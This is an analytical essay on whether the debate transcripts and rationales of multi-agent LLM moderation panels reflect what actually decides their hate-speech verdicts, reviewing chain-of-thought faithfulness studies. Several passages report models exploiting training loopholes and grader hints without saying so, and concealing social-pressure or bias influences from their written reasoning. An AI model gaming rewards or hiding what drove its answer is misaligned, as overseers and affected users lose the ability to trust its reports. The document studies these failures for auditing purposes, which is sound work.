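Many researchers who build moderation panels value the discussion itself, whatever it does for accuracy. An ordinary classifier might give the invented post about the street a score of 0.83, and the person who posted it would learn only that the score was over the limit. The panel's transcript would also show the objection about how residents have used such lines, and the reply to it. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) complain that a hateful-or-not label doesn't identify the group under attack or state the reasoning, which matters most when the hate is implicit. Lu, Bi and colleagues (2025) go further in *MV-Debate*, claiming that their panel for sarcasm, hate speech and misinformation in posts with images generates "transparent debate transcripts, supporting model debugging, auditing, and user trust".

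### Messages as part of the computation

The best argument for this view rests on the order of events. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a single model reads the policy and the post and gives its decision. Only then does a further prompt ask it for two or three sentences of explanation and some verbatim quotations from the policy. With $x$ for the post, $y$ for the decision and $e$ for the explanation, the process is

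$$y = f(x), \qquad e = g(x, y)$$

The explanation comes too late to affect the decision. A panel with two agents and a judge $J$ works differently:

$$m_1 = A_1(x), \qquad m_2 = A_2(x, m_1), \qquad y = J(x, m_1, m_2)$$

Here the judge receives the messages $m_1$ and $m_2$ before it reaches a verdict, so they are part of the computation that produces it, unlike an explanation written afterwards.

In some designs, some information can reach the judge only through a message. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a filter for recommended content in which one agent looks at the image and writes a structured description, but is not allowed to apply any rules. A second agent applies the rules to the post's text and that description. Suppose the invented post came with a photograph of foxes and the description left them out.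 The judge would have no way of knowing about the foxes, but anyone who compared the description with the photograph would see the omission.

Other designs let an auditor see exactly what an agent read before it changed its answer, but not why it changed it. In a hate-speech debate from *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026), each agent's prompt contains the other agent's answer and chain of thought, and an instruction to analyse that reasoning critically. The agent must then reply with only one word, "true" or "false".

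The argument from order is also limited because a function can ignore one of its inputs. A judge that receives $m_1$ and $m_2$ might decide from the post alone, or count the messages' labels and disregard their reasons, and the equations would look the same. A message that is an input can affect the verdict, but only experiments can establish whether it does.

### What a reader can find in a transcript

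Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICT*, offer some of the best examples of what a transcript can reveal. They started from the fact that datasets define hate speech differently. Of the five Korean datasets they used, one counts simple profanity as hate speech, for instance, and another exempts self-deprecation. Their panel turns these differences into a debate:

1. Five agents, one for each dataset, read the post together with that dataset's labelling rules and the three most similar posts from its labelled examples. Each answers "hate" or "non-hate" and gives a reason.
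2. The system sorts the reasons by side and hands them to two debaters, one for each side.
3. In the first round, the debaters argue. In the second, each may refute the other or agree, and so may change sides.
4. A judge reads the post and the debate, and gives a label and a "balanced reason".

One example post asks whether a person called Song Gain shouldn't be on "Mom's Diary: My Ugly Duckling", a Korean television show. Two of the five agents took the title for an insult, and the debater arguing that the post was hateful repeated the mistake. The other debater replied that the post might only be about appearing on the show. The first debater conceded in the second round, and the judge labelled the post non-hateful, as the dataset does. A reader can see the misreading, the reply to it and when the debater gave it up. A low hate score from a classifier would have been just as correct, but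 it would not have revealed that the system is liable to mistake titles for insults.

In another example, three of the five agents labelled the post "Is this even a country? Jaeang?" not hateful. The other two identified it as an attack on the former president Moon Jae-in, whose name sounds like "jaeang", the Korean word for "disaster". The debater for the majority conceded, and the judge labelled the post hateful. A majority vote would have labelled it not hateful, and the transcript records the argument against that label.

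Transcripts also let readers spot bad arguments. When the panel discussed the post "One idiot and the media are falling for it", a debater insisted that it contained no demeaning language. Anyone who reads the post can see that this is false. Checking whether an argument is grounded in the evidence requires no access to the models, which is a large part of the appeal of transcripts. But this check doesn't show whether the false claim affected the judge.

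Park and colleagues tested the panel on 400 posts from each dataset, half of them hateful, and repeated every experiment five times. Averaged over the five datasets, the full debate got 85.6 percent of posts right. A majority vote of the five agents got 80.4 percent, and the agent built from each dataset's own rules got 82.3 percent on that dataset. When the debate stopped after the first round, accuracy was 79.9 percent, slightly below the vote. The gain therefore came from the second round, in which debaters could concede, and this gives some support to the idea that the exchange matters. But the second round also gives the debaters another pass at the post, and the experiments had no reflection control to separate the two effects.

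The disagreements in these transcripts are at least not random. Each agent almost always repeated its own label across five runs (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, was between 0.88 and 0.99), while the five agents agreed with one another much less (0.33 to 0.53). So when one agent objects to a post, a reader can reasonably attribute the objection to that agent's rules and examples.

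A transcript can also correct a misleading impression left by the final rationale. In *Negotiating LLMs for Enhanced Hate Speech Classification and Interpretability*, Assaoka and Berton have two models negotiate over Portuguese tweets. In their example, GPT-4.1 Nano first labels a tweet about girlfriends being "temporary females" as disrespectful but not hate speech. The Brazilian model Sabiazinho 3 responds that the tweet is sexist. GPT-4.1 Nano then switches to "sexism" and cites its own earlier analysis as further support. Someone who read only this last message could easily miss that the earlier analysis had reached the opposite conclusion.

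### Two accounts of one consultation

Gajewska and colleagues propose a consultation system with stricter requirements for its rationale than any of the systems above. When the moderator agent is unsure, it consults a community agent, which represents the targeted group and draws on Wikipedia. For a text advocating that America return to how things were "in the South before", Wikipedia provides the history of slavery and the Jim Crow segregation laws. The moderator agent then combines the community agent's view with its own and writes a final justification, which must explicitly acknowledge how the advice affected the outcome. If that acknowledgment were faithful, it would be what an auditor wants, because it would report how the advice influenced the decision and not just list reasons for it.

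However, the algorithm printed in the same paper describes a different process. In the prose, the moderator agent asks for advice. In the algorithm, the consultation starts automatically when the moderator's score falls between two thresholds. The last step is

$$p_{\text{final}} = \text{CombineScores}(p_m, p_c, r_m, r_c)$$

where $p_m$ and $p_c$ are the scores from the moderator and the community agent, and $r_m$ and $r_c$ are their rationales. The paper does not define CombineScores, and the algorithm returns only the final score, with no justification.

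The published description is compatible with two ways of implementing CombineScores. Since the rationales are among the inputs, the moderator model could read both and reconsider. The justification might then report a real synthesis, though someone would still have to test that. CombineScores could also be an average that ignores the rationales. Suppose the moderator agent gives the street post 0.5, the community agent gives it 0.9, and the system removes anything above 0.6. The average is 0.7, so the system removes the post. A faithful explanation would be that the community agent's score raised the average above the limit. A justification that the history of such remarks persuaded the moderator agent would be false, because that agent's score stayed at 0.5.

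The paper's equations and implementation also differ in what the community agent reads. The equations turn the Wikipedia pages into a vector, a list of numbers that represents their content, whereas the implementation runs every agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written system prompt. An auditor can check a passage of text for errors about the group much more easily than a vector.

Gajewska and colleagues tested the system on ToxiGen, a collection of short, mostly machine-written statements in which nearly all the toxicity is implicit. They sampled 100 posts about each of six groups: Black people, Asians, Muslims, Jewish people, women and LGBTQ people. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful posts flagged and the share of harmless posts not flagged. The baselines used the same kind of model with simpler prompts.

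| Approach | Hateful posts caught (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 42 | 70 |
| Prompt with examples | 51 | 74 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 59 | 77 |
| Moderator agent without consultation | 35 | 68 |
| Moderator agent with consultation | 75 | 86 |

The row without consultation shows the average of the six results from the paper's ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes. The drop from 86 to 68 percent means that consultation changed many verdicts. The drop may overstate the benefit, though, because the moderator agent alone did worse than the plain prompt. The agent caught none of the hateful posts about LGBTQ people, while the plain prompt caught 43 percent. Perhaps an agent told to seek advice when unsure works badly without it.

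The ablation also removes the Wikipedia material and the community agent's score and reasons all at once. It is good evidence that something in the consultation affects the verdict, but it doesn't show whether the reasons do.

### What the decision-maker reads

A full log of a debate can contain many messages that never reached the agent that decided. In the system that Lu and colleagues built, for example, four agents are told to examine different aspects of a post. One examines explicit cues, one hidden meanings, one contradictions between text and image, and one the social context. Each answers yes or no with brief reasoning. A judge agent scores the answers, and a reflection agent points out errors. The two agents with the best scores then try again, and their revisions count only if the scores rise by at least 0.1 on average. The best response goes into a shared history, which all four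 agents read in the next round. After three rounds, or sooner if the agents agree, a summary agent delivers the verdict.

In the algorithm as written, the summary agent receives the history but not the post. This is close to ideal for inspection, since anything about the post that influences the last step has to pass through text that an auditor can read. But the history is much shorter than the transcript. In three rounds without agreement, the four agents write at least twelve responses, and only three enter the history, along with any feedback from the reflection agent. An auditor who finds a good objection among the rest can't assume that a later agent read it.

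Lu and colleagues kept the history short because it made the panel more accurate. When they passed along every response instead of only the best one, the Claude Sonnet 4 version's accuracy on sarcasm fell from 90.2 to 80.4 percent. Similarly, when Park and colleagues let debaters speak more often, the longer prompts led the judge to hallucinate.

The prosecutor, defender and judge in the system by Sun and colleagues fit this pattern too. The prosecutor presumes that a post is hateful, and the defender that it is innocent. The prosecutor first scans the post for explicit hate. If it finds any, it writes one accusation, the defender writes one rebuttal, and the judge decides from the post and the exchange. If it finds none, it searches for implicit hate. If it finds none of that either, the system dismisses the case without consulting the defender or the judge. If it does find implicit hate,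 the two sides argue for up to three turns before the judge decides.

Of 1,172 test posts, 748 got the single exchange, 250 got the full debate and 174 were dismissed. Every dismissed post was harmless. The only reason recorded for the dismissals is the stock phrase "No implicit risks". This is arguably faithful, since the prosecutor's failure to find anything did decide the outcome, but it gives a reader nothing to examine. Sending every post to the full debate would produce a fuller record, but it lowered accuracy on the six-way task of naming the type of hate from 80.0 to 74.5 percent.

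A platform could log everything anyway, but it would have to mark which messages each agent received. Otherwise, readers would credit the verdict to arguments that could not have affected it.

Designers sometimes withhold debaters' text from the judge on purpose. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), which concerns errors in model responses and not moderation, includes a prompt that instructs each debater to write private reasoning and then an argument. The prompt states that the judge sees only the argument. If moderation panels did the same, a transcript of the arguments would contain everything the judge read but would omit how each debater arrived at its case.

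A reader inspecting a decision needs the agents' instructions as much as their messages. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that adapts to each user's sensitivities. A manager agent picks one to three expert agents for each post and writes part of their prompts. In one example, the part written for a sociologist agent describes the user as highly sensitive to attacks on identity and directs the agent to focus on "implicit othering". If the sociologist agent then reports implicit othering, a reader who hasn't seen the instruction will take the report for an independent finding.

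### What the papers measured

The five papers with the fullest accounts of their panels all make some claim about explanation, and all of them evaluate classification.

| Paper | Claim about explanation | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gajewska and colleagues | The final justification acknowledges how community input affected the outcome, and the framework addresses interpretability | Hateful posts caught, harmless posts left alone, balanced accuracy, F1 |
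| Park and colleagues | The debate yields a strong justification, and the judge gives a balanced reason | Accuracy, consistency of labels over repeated runs |
| Lu and colleagues | Transcripts support debugging, auditing and user trust | Accuracy, F1 |
| Sun and colleagues | The system is more interpretable than existing methods | Accuracy, recall, F1 |
| Assaoka and Berton | The technique is interpretable and lets people track the models' reasoning | Accuracy, precision, recall, F1, Cohen's kappa |

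The accuracy results are mostly good. The best version of Lu and colleagues' panel averaged 84.9 percent across three tasks of 500 posts each, compared with 77.1 percent for the best single model. The rival debate systems ran on open models, so it is fairer to compare them with the panel's open-model version. That version beat the strongest rival on average accuracy (80.5 to 77.0 percent) but lost on average F1 (73.1 to 76.6).

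Sun and colleagues built their own test set of image and text pairs. Models wrote many of the captions so that the hate would arise only when the image and text were combined. On the simpler question of whether a post was hateful, GPT-5's score rose from 74.3 to 88.1 percent when it judged a debate instead of answering alone, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose only from 81.9 to 83.0 percent. In Assaoka and Berton's study, negotiation raised the better model's average F1 across eleven types of hate from 0.33 to 0.36.

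None of these figures is direct evidence about faithfulness. The most relevant result is an ablation in which Sun and colleagues varied the debaters and the judge separately, using a weaker model (Qwen-VL-Plus) and a stronger one (Qwen3-VL-Plus). The table gives percentage accuracy on the six-way task.

| Judge | No debate | Weaker debaters | Stronger debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 61.4 | 62.0 | 70.3 |
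| Stronger model | 70.6 | 73.8 | 80.0 |

Better debaters raised accuracy by 6 to 8 points when the judge stayed the same. A judge that ignored the debate would not have benefited, so this is indirect evidence that the messages are part of the computation. Two things weaken this evidence. The prosecutor also decides which posts are debated and which the system dismisses, so a stronger prosecutor could raise accuracy without persuading the judge. And each message contains both a conclusion and an argument, so the judge may have followed better conclusions while paying little attention to the reasons.

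One evaluation does include a "faithfulness" score, but it measures evidence grounding, meaning whether the output is true to the input and free of hallucinations. In *From Static Analysis to Audience Dissemination* (2026), a language model rated 100 reasoning chains from a panel that detects controversial content. The ratings covered five qualities, including clarity, coherence and faithfulness, and the paper concludes from them that the system is highly interpretable.

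A brief search of recent preprints found no direct test of whether a moderation panel's transcript or rationale matches what produced its verdict. Such a test may exist elsewhere, but the papers that introduced these panels don't cite one to support their claims about transparency. A test would not be hard to run in the consultation system, where a tester could keep the community agent's score but replace its rationale with one about a different group. If the final score stayed the same but the justification credited the new rationale, the acknowledgment of community input would be unfaithful in that case.

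## The view that written reasons are often not the operative ones

The first argument against relying on debate transcripts is that if a single model can leave out what decided its answer, so can an agent in a debate and a judge model writing the verdict. Many researchers assume that written reasoning does show how a model reached its answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that built chain of thought into a model or a dataset, 244 also treated it as a way of interpreting the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 out of 42 did.

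### Stereotypes missing from the reasons

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) produced the best-known early evidence for this view in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They changed prompts in ways that should have made no difference, such as adding an answer credited to an expert. These changes affected the models' answers but weren't mentioned in their chains of thought.

The questions most relevant to moderation were about social bias. The models gave answers that fitted stereotypes and justified them on other grounds, without mentioning the stereotype. In an invented example, a Somali neighbour and a Polish neighbour are standing near a broken window, and the Somali neighbour is holding a bag. A model names him as the likely culprit and cites the bag. The tester then gives the bag to the Polish neighbour. If the model still names the Somali neighbour, now citing his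 empty hands as a sign that he has just thrown something, then neither the bag nor the empty hands settled the answer. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, and the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

A forum post that disputes much of this literature, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes the experiment as a test of a simple causal picture, in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning produces the answer. With $x$ for the question, $c$ for the chain of thought and $y$ for the answer, the alternative is

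$$c = g(x), \qquad y = f(x, c)$$

When a model answers, it can still read the question $x$ as well as its written reasoning $c$. If $c$ stays roughly the same while the answer $y$ changes with some feature of $x$ that $c$ never mentions, the feature must have affected the answer by a route other than $c$. Likewise, a judge model that reads both the post and the transcript can be influenced by features of the post that the transcript never mentions.

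### Reasoning that the answer did not need

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning itself. They had a model with 175 billion parameters answer eight sets of multiple-choice questions after a chain of thought averaging four sentences. They then cut the reasoning short and made the model answer early. The table gives results for five of the sets. A score of 0 means the early answers always matched the final one.

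| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Early-answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 |
| Logic from a civil-service exam (LogiQA) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 |

The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on the school science questions and more than 60 percent of the time on algebra. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied on the text where it could not do the task without it. However, gains in accuracy alone are a poor guide to this reliance. Reasoning improved accuracy on the logic questions by only one point, yet those questions had the second-highest score, so the text was changing answers without making them much more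 accurate.

Some of their results support the written reasons. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy over answering immediately, so the benefit didn't come from extra computing time alone. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that the wording carries useful information hidden from readers. When the model did use the text, it seems to have used the content that a reader would see.

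Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of their tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* recounts that the trend was uneven, with a 13-billion-parameter model scoring higher than both smaller and larger ones, and that all the models came from one proprietary family. But if faithfulness declines because capable models can answer without writing out their reasoning, the decline should have spread to more tasks since 2023.

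More recently, Boppana and colleagues probed models' internal activations and found that the models often commit to an answer early in their reasoning and then keep writing, according to Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026).

### Hints that reasoning models leave out

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, disclose somewhat more about what influences their answers than ordinary models do. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), seven ordinary models rarely mentioned the cues that influenced them. Reasoning models from Qwen, Google and DeepSeek mentioned them more often, but the rates varied widely from one cue to another.

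Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions for *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, according to figures Young cites. Rewarding the models for correct answers during training made their reasoning somewhat more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. The researchers also trained models in environments with loopholes that earned a high score illegitimately. The models learned to exploit these but mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

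That last result is worrying for moderation because platforms have many past decisions to train models on. If past moderators removed posts in one dialect more readily than equivalent posts in another, a model rewarded for matching their decisions could learn to use dialect as a shortcut without mentioning it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young used the same six types of hint on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. The table shows how often the models' reasoning acknowledged five types of hint, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the stricter of the classifiers described earlier. It omits the sixth type, which moved the target answer to the top of the list and influenced only 186 answers.

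| Type of hint | What the prompt tells the model | Influenced cases acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 |
| Metadata | A data label lists this answer as the key | 69.9 |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 |
| Unethical information | This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4 |

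Models acknowledged rule-breaking hints most often and social pressure least often. Young suggests that training may encourage models to flag ethical violations, whereas admitting deference may conflict with training to reason independently. Young also reports a result from Cornish and Rogers (2025), who gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6 percent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of the helpful ones, which also suggests that the type of influence matters.

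These results are discouraging for panels. In each round of a debate, an agent may see its own earlier label and other agents' opinions, and these resemble the two types of hint that models acknowledged least. A filter's flag would probably look like helpful information to the model, and it does not resemble an improperly obtained answer.

The rates also differed greatly between models, from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained almost none of the difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3 and 81.0 percent. A single model's rate can also vary with the type of influence. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader hint in 96.4 percent of cases and the professor's opinion in 24.2 percent. Since most debate designs run every agent on the same model, the agents in a panel may tend to omit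 the same influences.

Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, nearly twice the 39 percent from Chen, Benton and colleagues. The hints in *Lie to Me* were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the classifier may have counted more kinds of acknowledgment. Neither 25 nor 39 percent should therefore be treated as a general rate at which models disclose their reasons. Most hints also didn't change the answer. In about one in ten of the 29,880 runs with a written hint, the hint changed the answer and the reasoning didn't acknowledge it.

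That still leaves many unexplained answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) extends the finding to ordinary prompts, in which researchers have planted nothing.

A platform's users would normally receive a short rationale, not the model's whole chain of thought. For *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young took 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words associated with that hint. Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 percent of cases, in both places in 32.4 percent, in neither in 11.8 percent, and only in the visible answer in 0.5 percent. None of the 819 visible answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, contained any of the words.

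The search was crude because it counted words such as "source" and "evaluation", which can easily turn up in a long chain of thought for other reasons. The prompt also asked the models to select one answer, so they may have left out the hint for brevity. Whatever the cause, if a panel's agents exchange only their visible answers, the transcript will omit the text where they were most likely to mention an influence.

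### Rationales for hate-speech verdicts

All these experiments used exam questions or puzzles, which have right answers and no policy to apply. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, evaluate explanations of hate-speech verdicts directly. Their score is the average of four parts:

- **Conclusion:** the explanation states whether the post is hateful.
- **Quotation faithfulness:** the explanation quotes part of the post, and the quoted words affect the verdict.
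- **Target group:** the explanation names a protected group from a list, by default one from the United Nations.
- **Consistency:** the verdict fits the scores for quotation and target group.

Only quotation faithfulness tests whether the explanation matches what produced the verdict. The tester hides the quoted words and measures how far the model's probability of "hateful" moves from its original value $p$ to a new value $p'$:

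$$\mathrm{QF} = \begin{cases} |p - p'| & \text{if the verdict is "hateful"}\\ 1 - |p - p'| & \text{if the verdict is "not hateful"} \end{cases}$$

An explanation that quotes nothing, or the whole post, scores 0. For the invented post about the street, suppose the model puts the probability of "hateful" at 0.85. A rationale that quotes "another family of them" and "there goes the street" scores 0.60 if hiding those phrases lowers the probability to 0.25. A rationale that quotes only "moved in" scores 0.02 if hiding those words lowers it to 0.83.

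Hu and Lee tested seven models on six datasets in English, Chinese and Korean. Accuracy was a poor guide to whether the quoted words mattered. On HateCheck, an English dataset with mostly explicit hate, Mistral-7B labelled 85 percent of posts correctly and Qwen-7B 83 percent, but their quotation scores were 0.16 and 0.63. GPT-4o had the highest quotation score on every dataset, between 0.68 and 0.85. Larger models did not always have higher quotation scores. On HateXplain, another English dataset, accuracy rose from 31 percent in the smallest of Google's Gemma models to 57 percent in the largest, while the quotation score rose from 0.29 in the smallest to 0.45 in the middle version, then fell to 0.37 in the largest.

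These scores have several weaknesses. When the verdict is "not hateful", an explanation gets a nearly perfect score for quoting words that make no difference, which is easy to do with a harmless post. The consistency check requires a quotation score below 0.3 for such verdicts, but the quotation formula as printed gives good quotations a score near 1. GPT-4o's reported averages on HASOC, one of the datasets with implicit hate, could not all come from the printed formulas, so the code probably computes something different.

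A rationale can also pass the quotation test while omitting the deciding factor. In the earlier case, swapping "Polish" for "Somali" flipped the verdict. Hiding "there goes the street" might well keep that post from being removed, so a rationale that quoted only that phrase would still score well on the test, even though it left out nationality.

Three human annotators read 600 of GPT-4o's explanations and judged, among other things, whether the quoted text influenced the prediction. Hu and Lee report strong agreement between these judgments and their own scores. Like the experts who labelled FaithCoT-Bench, the annotators could only judge whether the quotation looked influential. Their agreement with the scores suggests that people can often guess which words matter in a hateful post, where a slur may be an obvious candidate. The agreement is weaker evidence about posts where something less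 visible decided the verdict.

*Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (Mothilal, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models keep to their own stated reasons. The model first decides whether a text is toxic and lists its reasons. The researchers then show it the text and the list and ask whether it needs further reasons. If the model called the text toxic, they also present each reason alone and ask whether it is enough. If the model called the text non-toxic, they remove one reason at a time and ask whether the rest need supplementing.

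The test covered three Llama models and Ministral-8B on five datasets. All four models initially gave plausible reasons. When asked again whether those reasons were sufficient, Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, answered yes for more than 90 percent of texts. Llama-3.1-8B answered yes for about 40 to 60 percent of texts, but gave extra reasons at least 80 percent of the time. Ministral-8B answered yes only three times across all the datasets.

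The models did even worse with single reasons. On a 0-to-1 scale of how far a model treats each reason as enough by itself to make a text toxic, Llama-3.3-70B averaged between 0.06 and 0.14, depending on the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B did better, at 0.34 to 0.38, though its output often labeled a reason sufficient and then added more reasons.

A model can answer correctly and still score low here, because Mothilal and colleagues assume that any one toxic element makes a text toxic, but reasons can work together. "Another family of them" might be neutral on its own, and "there goes the street" might be about roadworks. If a model removed the street post because of the combination, the correct answer would be that neither phrase was enough. Some failures also look like trouble following instructions. When asked whether their reasons were sufficient, the smaller models often repeated that the text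 was toxic.

Mothilal and colleagues present their measure as distinct from faithfulness. A model that keeps to its reasons is self-consistent, but it could be defending the same invented reason every time. If it abandons a reason, there are some grounds for doubting that the reason settled the original verdict, but the later answer responds to a new prompt and may have different causes.

Reward models, which score other models' outputs and often guide their training, can also give lower scores to explanations that include necessary information. In *HARM*, Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) had language models explain offensive posts with increasing amounts of human annotation: none, then whether the post was offensive, then also which group it targeted and what stereotype it implied. Existing reward models gave lower scores to the explanations written with more of this information, apparently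 because those explanations contained more offensive language. Their own reward model, HARM, corrects for this. Developers who train moderation models on the usual scores may be teaching those models to leave the stereotype out of the rationale. This omission would resemble the one Turpin and colleagues found, although here the stereotype comes from the post and not necessarily from the model.

The scores in these three papers mostly concern the quality of the argument:

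| Score | What it checks | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation faithfulness (Hu and Lee) | Whether the quoted words affect the verdict | Faithfulness, in part |
| Conclusion and target group (Hu and Lee) | Whether the explanation states a verdict and names a group | Argument quality |
| Consistency (Hu and Lee) | Whether verdict, quotation and group fit together | A mixture of both |
| Relevance and variety of reasons (Mothilal and colleagues) | Whether the reasons engage with the text without repeating one another | Argument quality |
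| Upholding reasons (Mothilal and colleagues) | Whether the model keeps to its reasons when asked again | Argument quality and self-consistency |
| HARM's reward (Vecchi and colleagues) | Whether the explanation captures what makes a post offensive | Argument quality |

An overall score can hide this difference. In one of Hu and Lee's examples, replacing a real quotation with a phrase that isn't in the post lowers the explanation's total from 1 to 0.5. Keeping the quotation but failing to name the targeted group also lowers it to 0.5, although that explanation doesn't misreport the post.

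Models can also change sensitive material before they reach a verdict. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise pairs of documents that differed only in whether the main claim agreed with the models' beliefs. They use "faithfulness" to mean reporting the source accurately, which is closer to evidence grounding. Every alignment-trained model was less accurate when reporting claims it disagreed with. The gap was 26.1 percentage points for Llama-3.1-70B, and it grew to 40.7 when the prompt asked for a chain of thought. Sometimes a summary reversed the claim without any sign of the change.

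The documents average 264 words and read like institutional reports, so the rates may not carry over to social media posts. But some panels give the judge only a summary written by another agent. If that agent softened a hateful claim, the judge could faithfully explain its verdict on the softened version.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

The main reply to the sceptics is that their experiments used influences too simple to require written reasoning. A commenter on the forum post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* points out that a model can take in an obvious hint within a single forward pass, the computation that produces a word or part of a word, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. But when a task requires a long chain of dependent steps, the model may have to write down intermediate results to use them.

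*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad and tests when a model needs it. The researchers collected mathematics problems that the models had failed ten times out of ten, and added clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others required the model to do a calculation or solve a riddle. For each clue, the researchers measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer when it could not reason in writing. They classed a clue as trivial if this probability was at least 99 percent and as requiring written reasoning if it was at most 1 percent.

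Among 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is generous, because a model that wrote out the calculation would pass even if it claimed to have seen it in a dream. When METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, reasoning was not reliably faithful, even for complex clues. The result therefore shows that models wrote down the steps they needed, not that they were honest about where their information came from.

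METR also asked another model to judge whether a clue had been used, based only on the problem, the reasoning and the answer. This model caught 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of those that did not. It caught about 99 percent even when the clue was trivial. A chain of thought can therefore reveal an influence without stating it. However, METR's unusual prompt, written to make the tested models use the clues reliably, may have made them mention the clues more often than they otherwise would.

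The reply considerably weakens the sceptics' case about long reasoning, but it concedes that the three clues taken from Anthropic's earlier tests (a professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata and a visible grading function) were trivial for every model METR tested. If simple influences like these are the ones that matter, the models' failure to mention them still counts against their explanations.

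### Where a short moderation judgment falls

None of the studies of hate-speech explanations described above forces a model to give its verdict early, so the evidence on moderation is indirect. In the consultation experiments by Gajewska and colleagues, the results for the plain and chain-of-thought prompts imply that asking for reasoning changed at least 17 verdicts per 100 hateful posts and about 3 per 100 harmless ones. Other changes may have cancelled out, and the prompts may have differed in more than the request for reasoning.

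By those figures, the average implicit post falls between the school science questions and the algebra. The model could reach many, but not all, of its verdicts without being asked to reason. It may recognise an open slur immediately, but it may need written reasoning to handle a long thread, or a policy that permits quoting a slur to condemn it except when the quotation identifies a private person. When the model needs written reasoning, a missing or mistaken step is more likely to be a real fault in how it reached its verdict.

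However, even when a model must write out its reasoning to reach a verdict, a bias can change that verdict without being written down. An auditor may worry that a panel treats "Somali" differently from "Polish", penalises a dialect, or follows the filter's flag. A model can pick up any of these cues as easily as a professor's opinion. It could write out every step of the policy analysis and still read an ambiguous phrase more harshly because of the family's nationality. METR's argument gives no reason to expect that influence to appear in the text.

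Such an influence would also be harder to detect from the reasoning than METR's clues were. If a model suddenly produces the right answer to a mathematics problem it can't solve, the answer itself shows that it used the clue. METR also replaced multiple-choice questions with problems whose answers were hard to guess. But moderation often has only two verdicts, and a competent writer can defend either one when a post is ambiguous.

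Reading the panel's written reasoning is therefore a sensible way for an auditor to check whether the panel overlooked an exception in a complicated policy. But to find out whether nationality or dialect affects the verdict, the auditor needs to change that feature and run the panel again.

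## The view that reasons are for contesting a decision

On the third view, the purpose of a moderation rationale is to give users whose posts were removed a stated reason to argue against, since they usually want the posts back. The rationale justifies the decision by claiming that the post contains certain words, that the policy contains a certain rule, and that the words break the rule. Anyone who has the post and the policy can check those claims, regardless of what caused the verdict.

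### Justifying a decision and explaining its cause

Suppose again that the filter's flag alone decided the case of the invented post about the street. The author receives the rationale about "another family of them", replies that the new neighbours are foxes, and attaches a photograph. A human moderator sees that the rule about ethnicity and religion doesn't apply and restores the post. The rationale was unfaithful, but the author could tell from it which claim to rebut.

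Whether a rationale justifies a verdict depends only on the post, the policy, the verdict and the rationale itself. Whether the rationale is faithful also depends on the system that made the decision. If the platform replaced the panel with a coin flip and the result was "remove", the same rationale would justify the removal equally well, but it would be a false account of how the removal came about.

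The usual comparison is with the written reasons of courts. A judge may reach a view on a hunch and find the legal argument afterwards. A court of appeal asks whether the evidence supports the findings of fact and whether the law supports the outcome, without trying to reconstruct the hunch.

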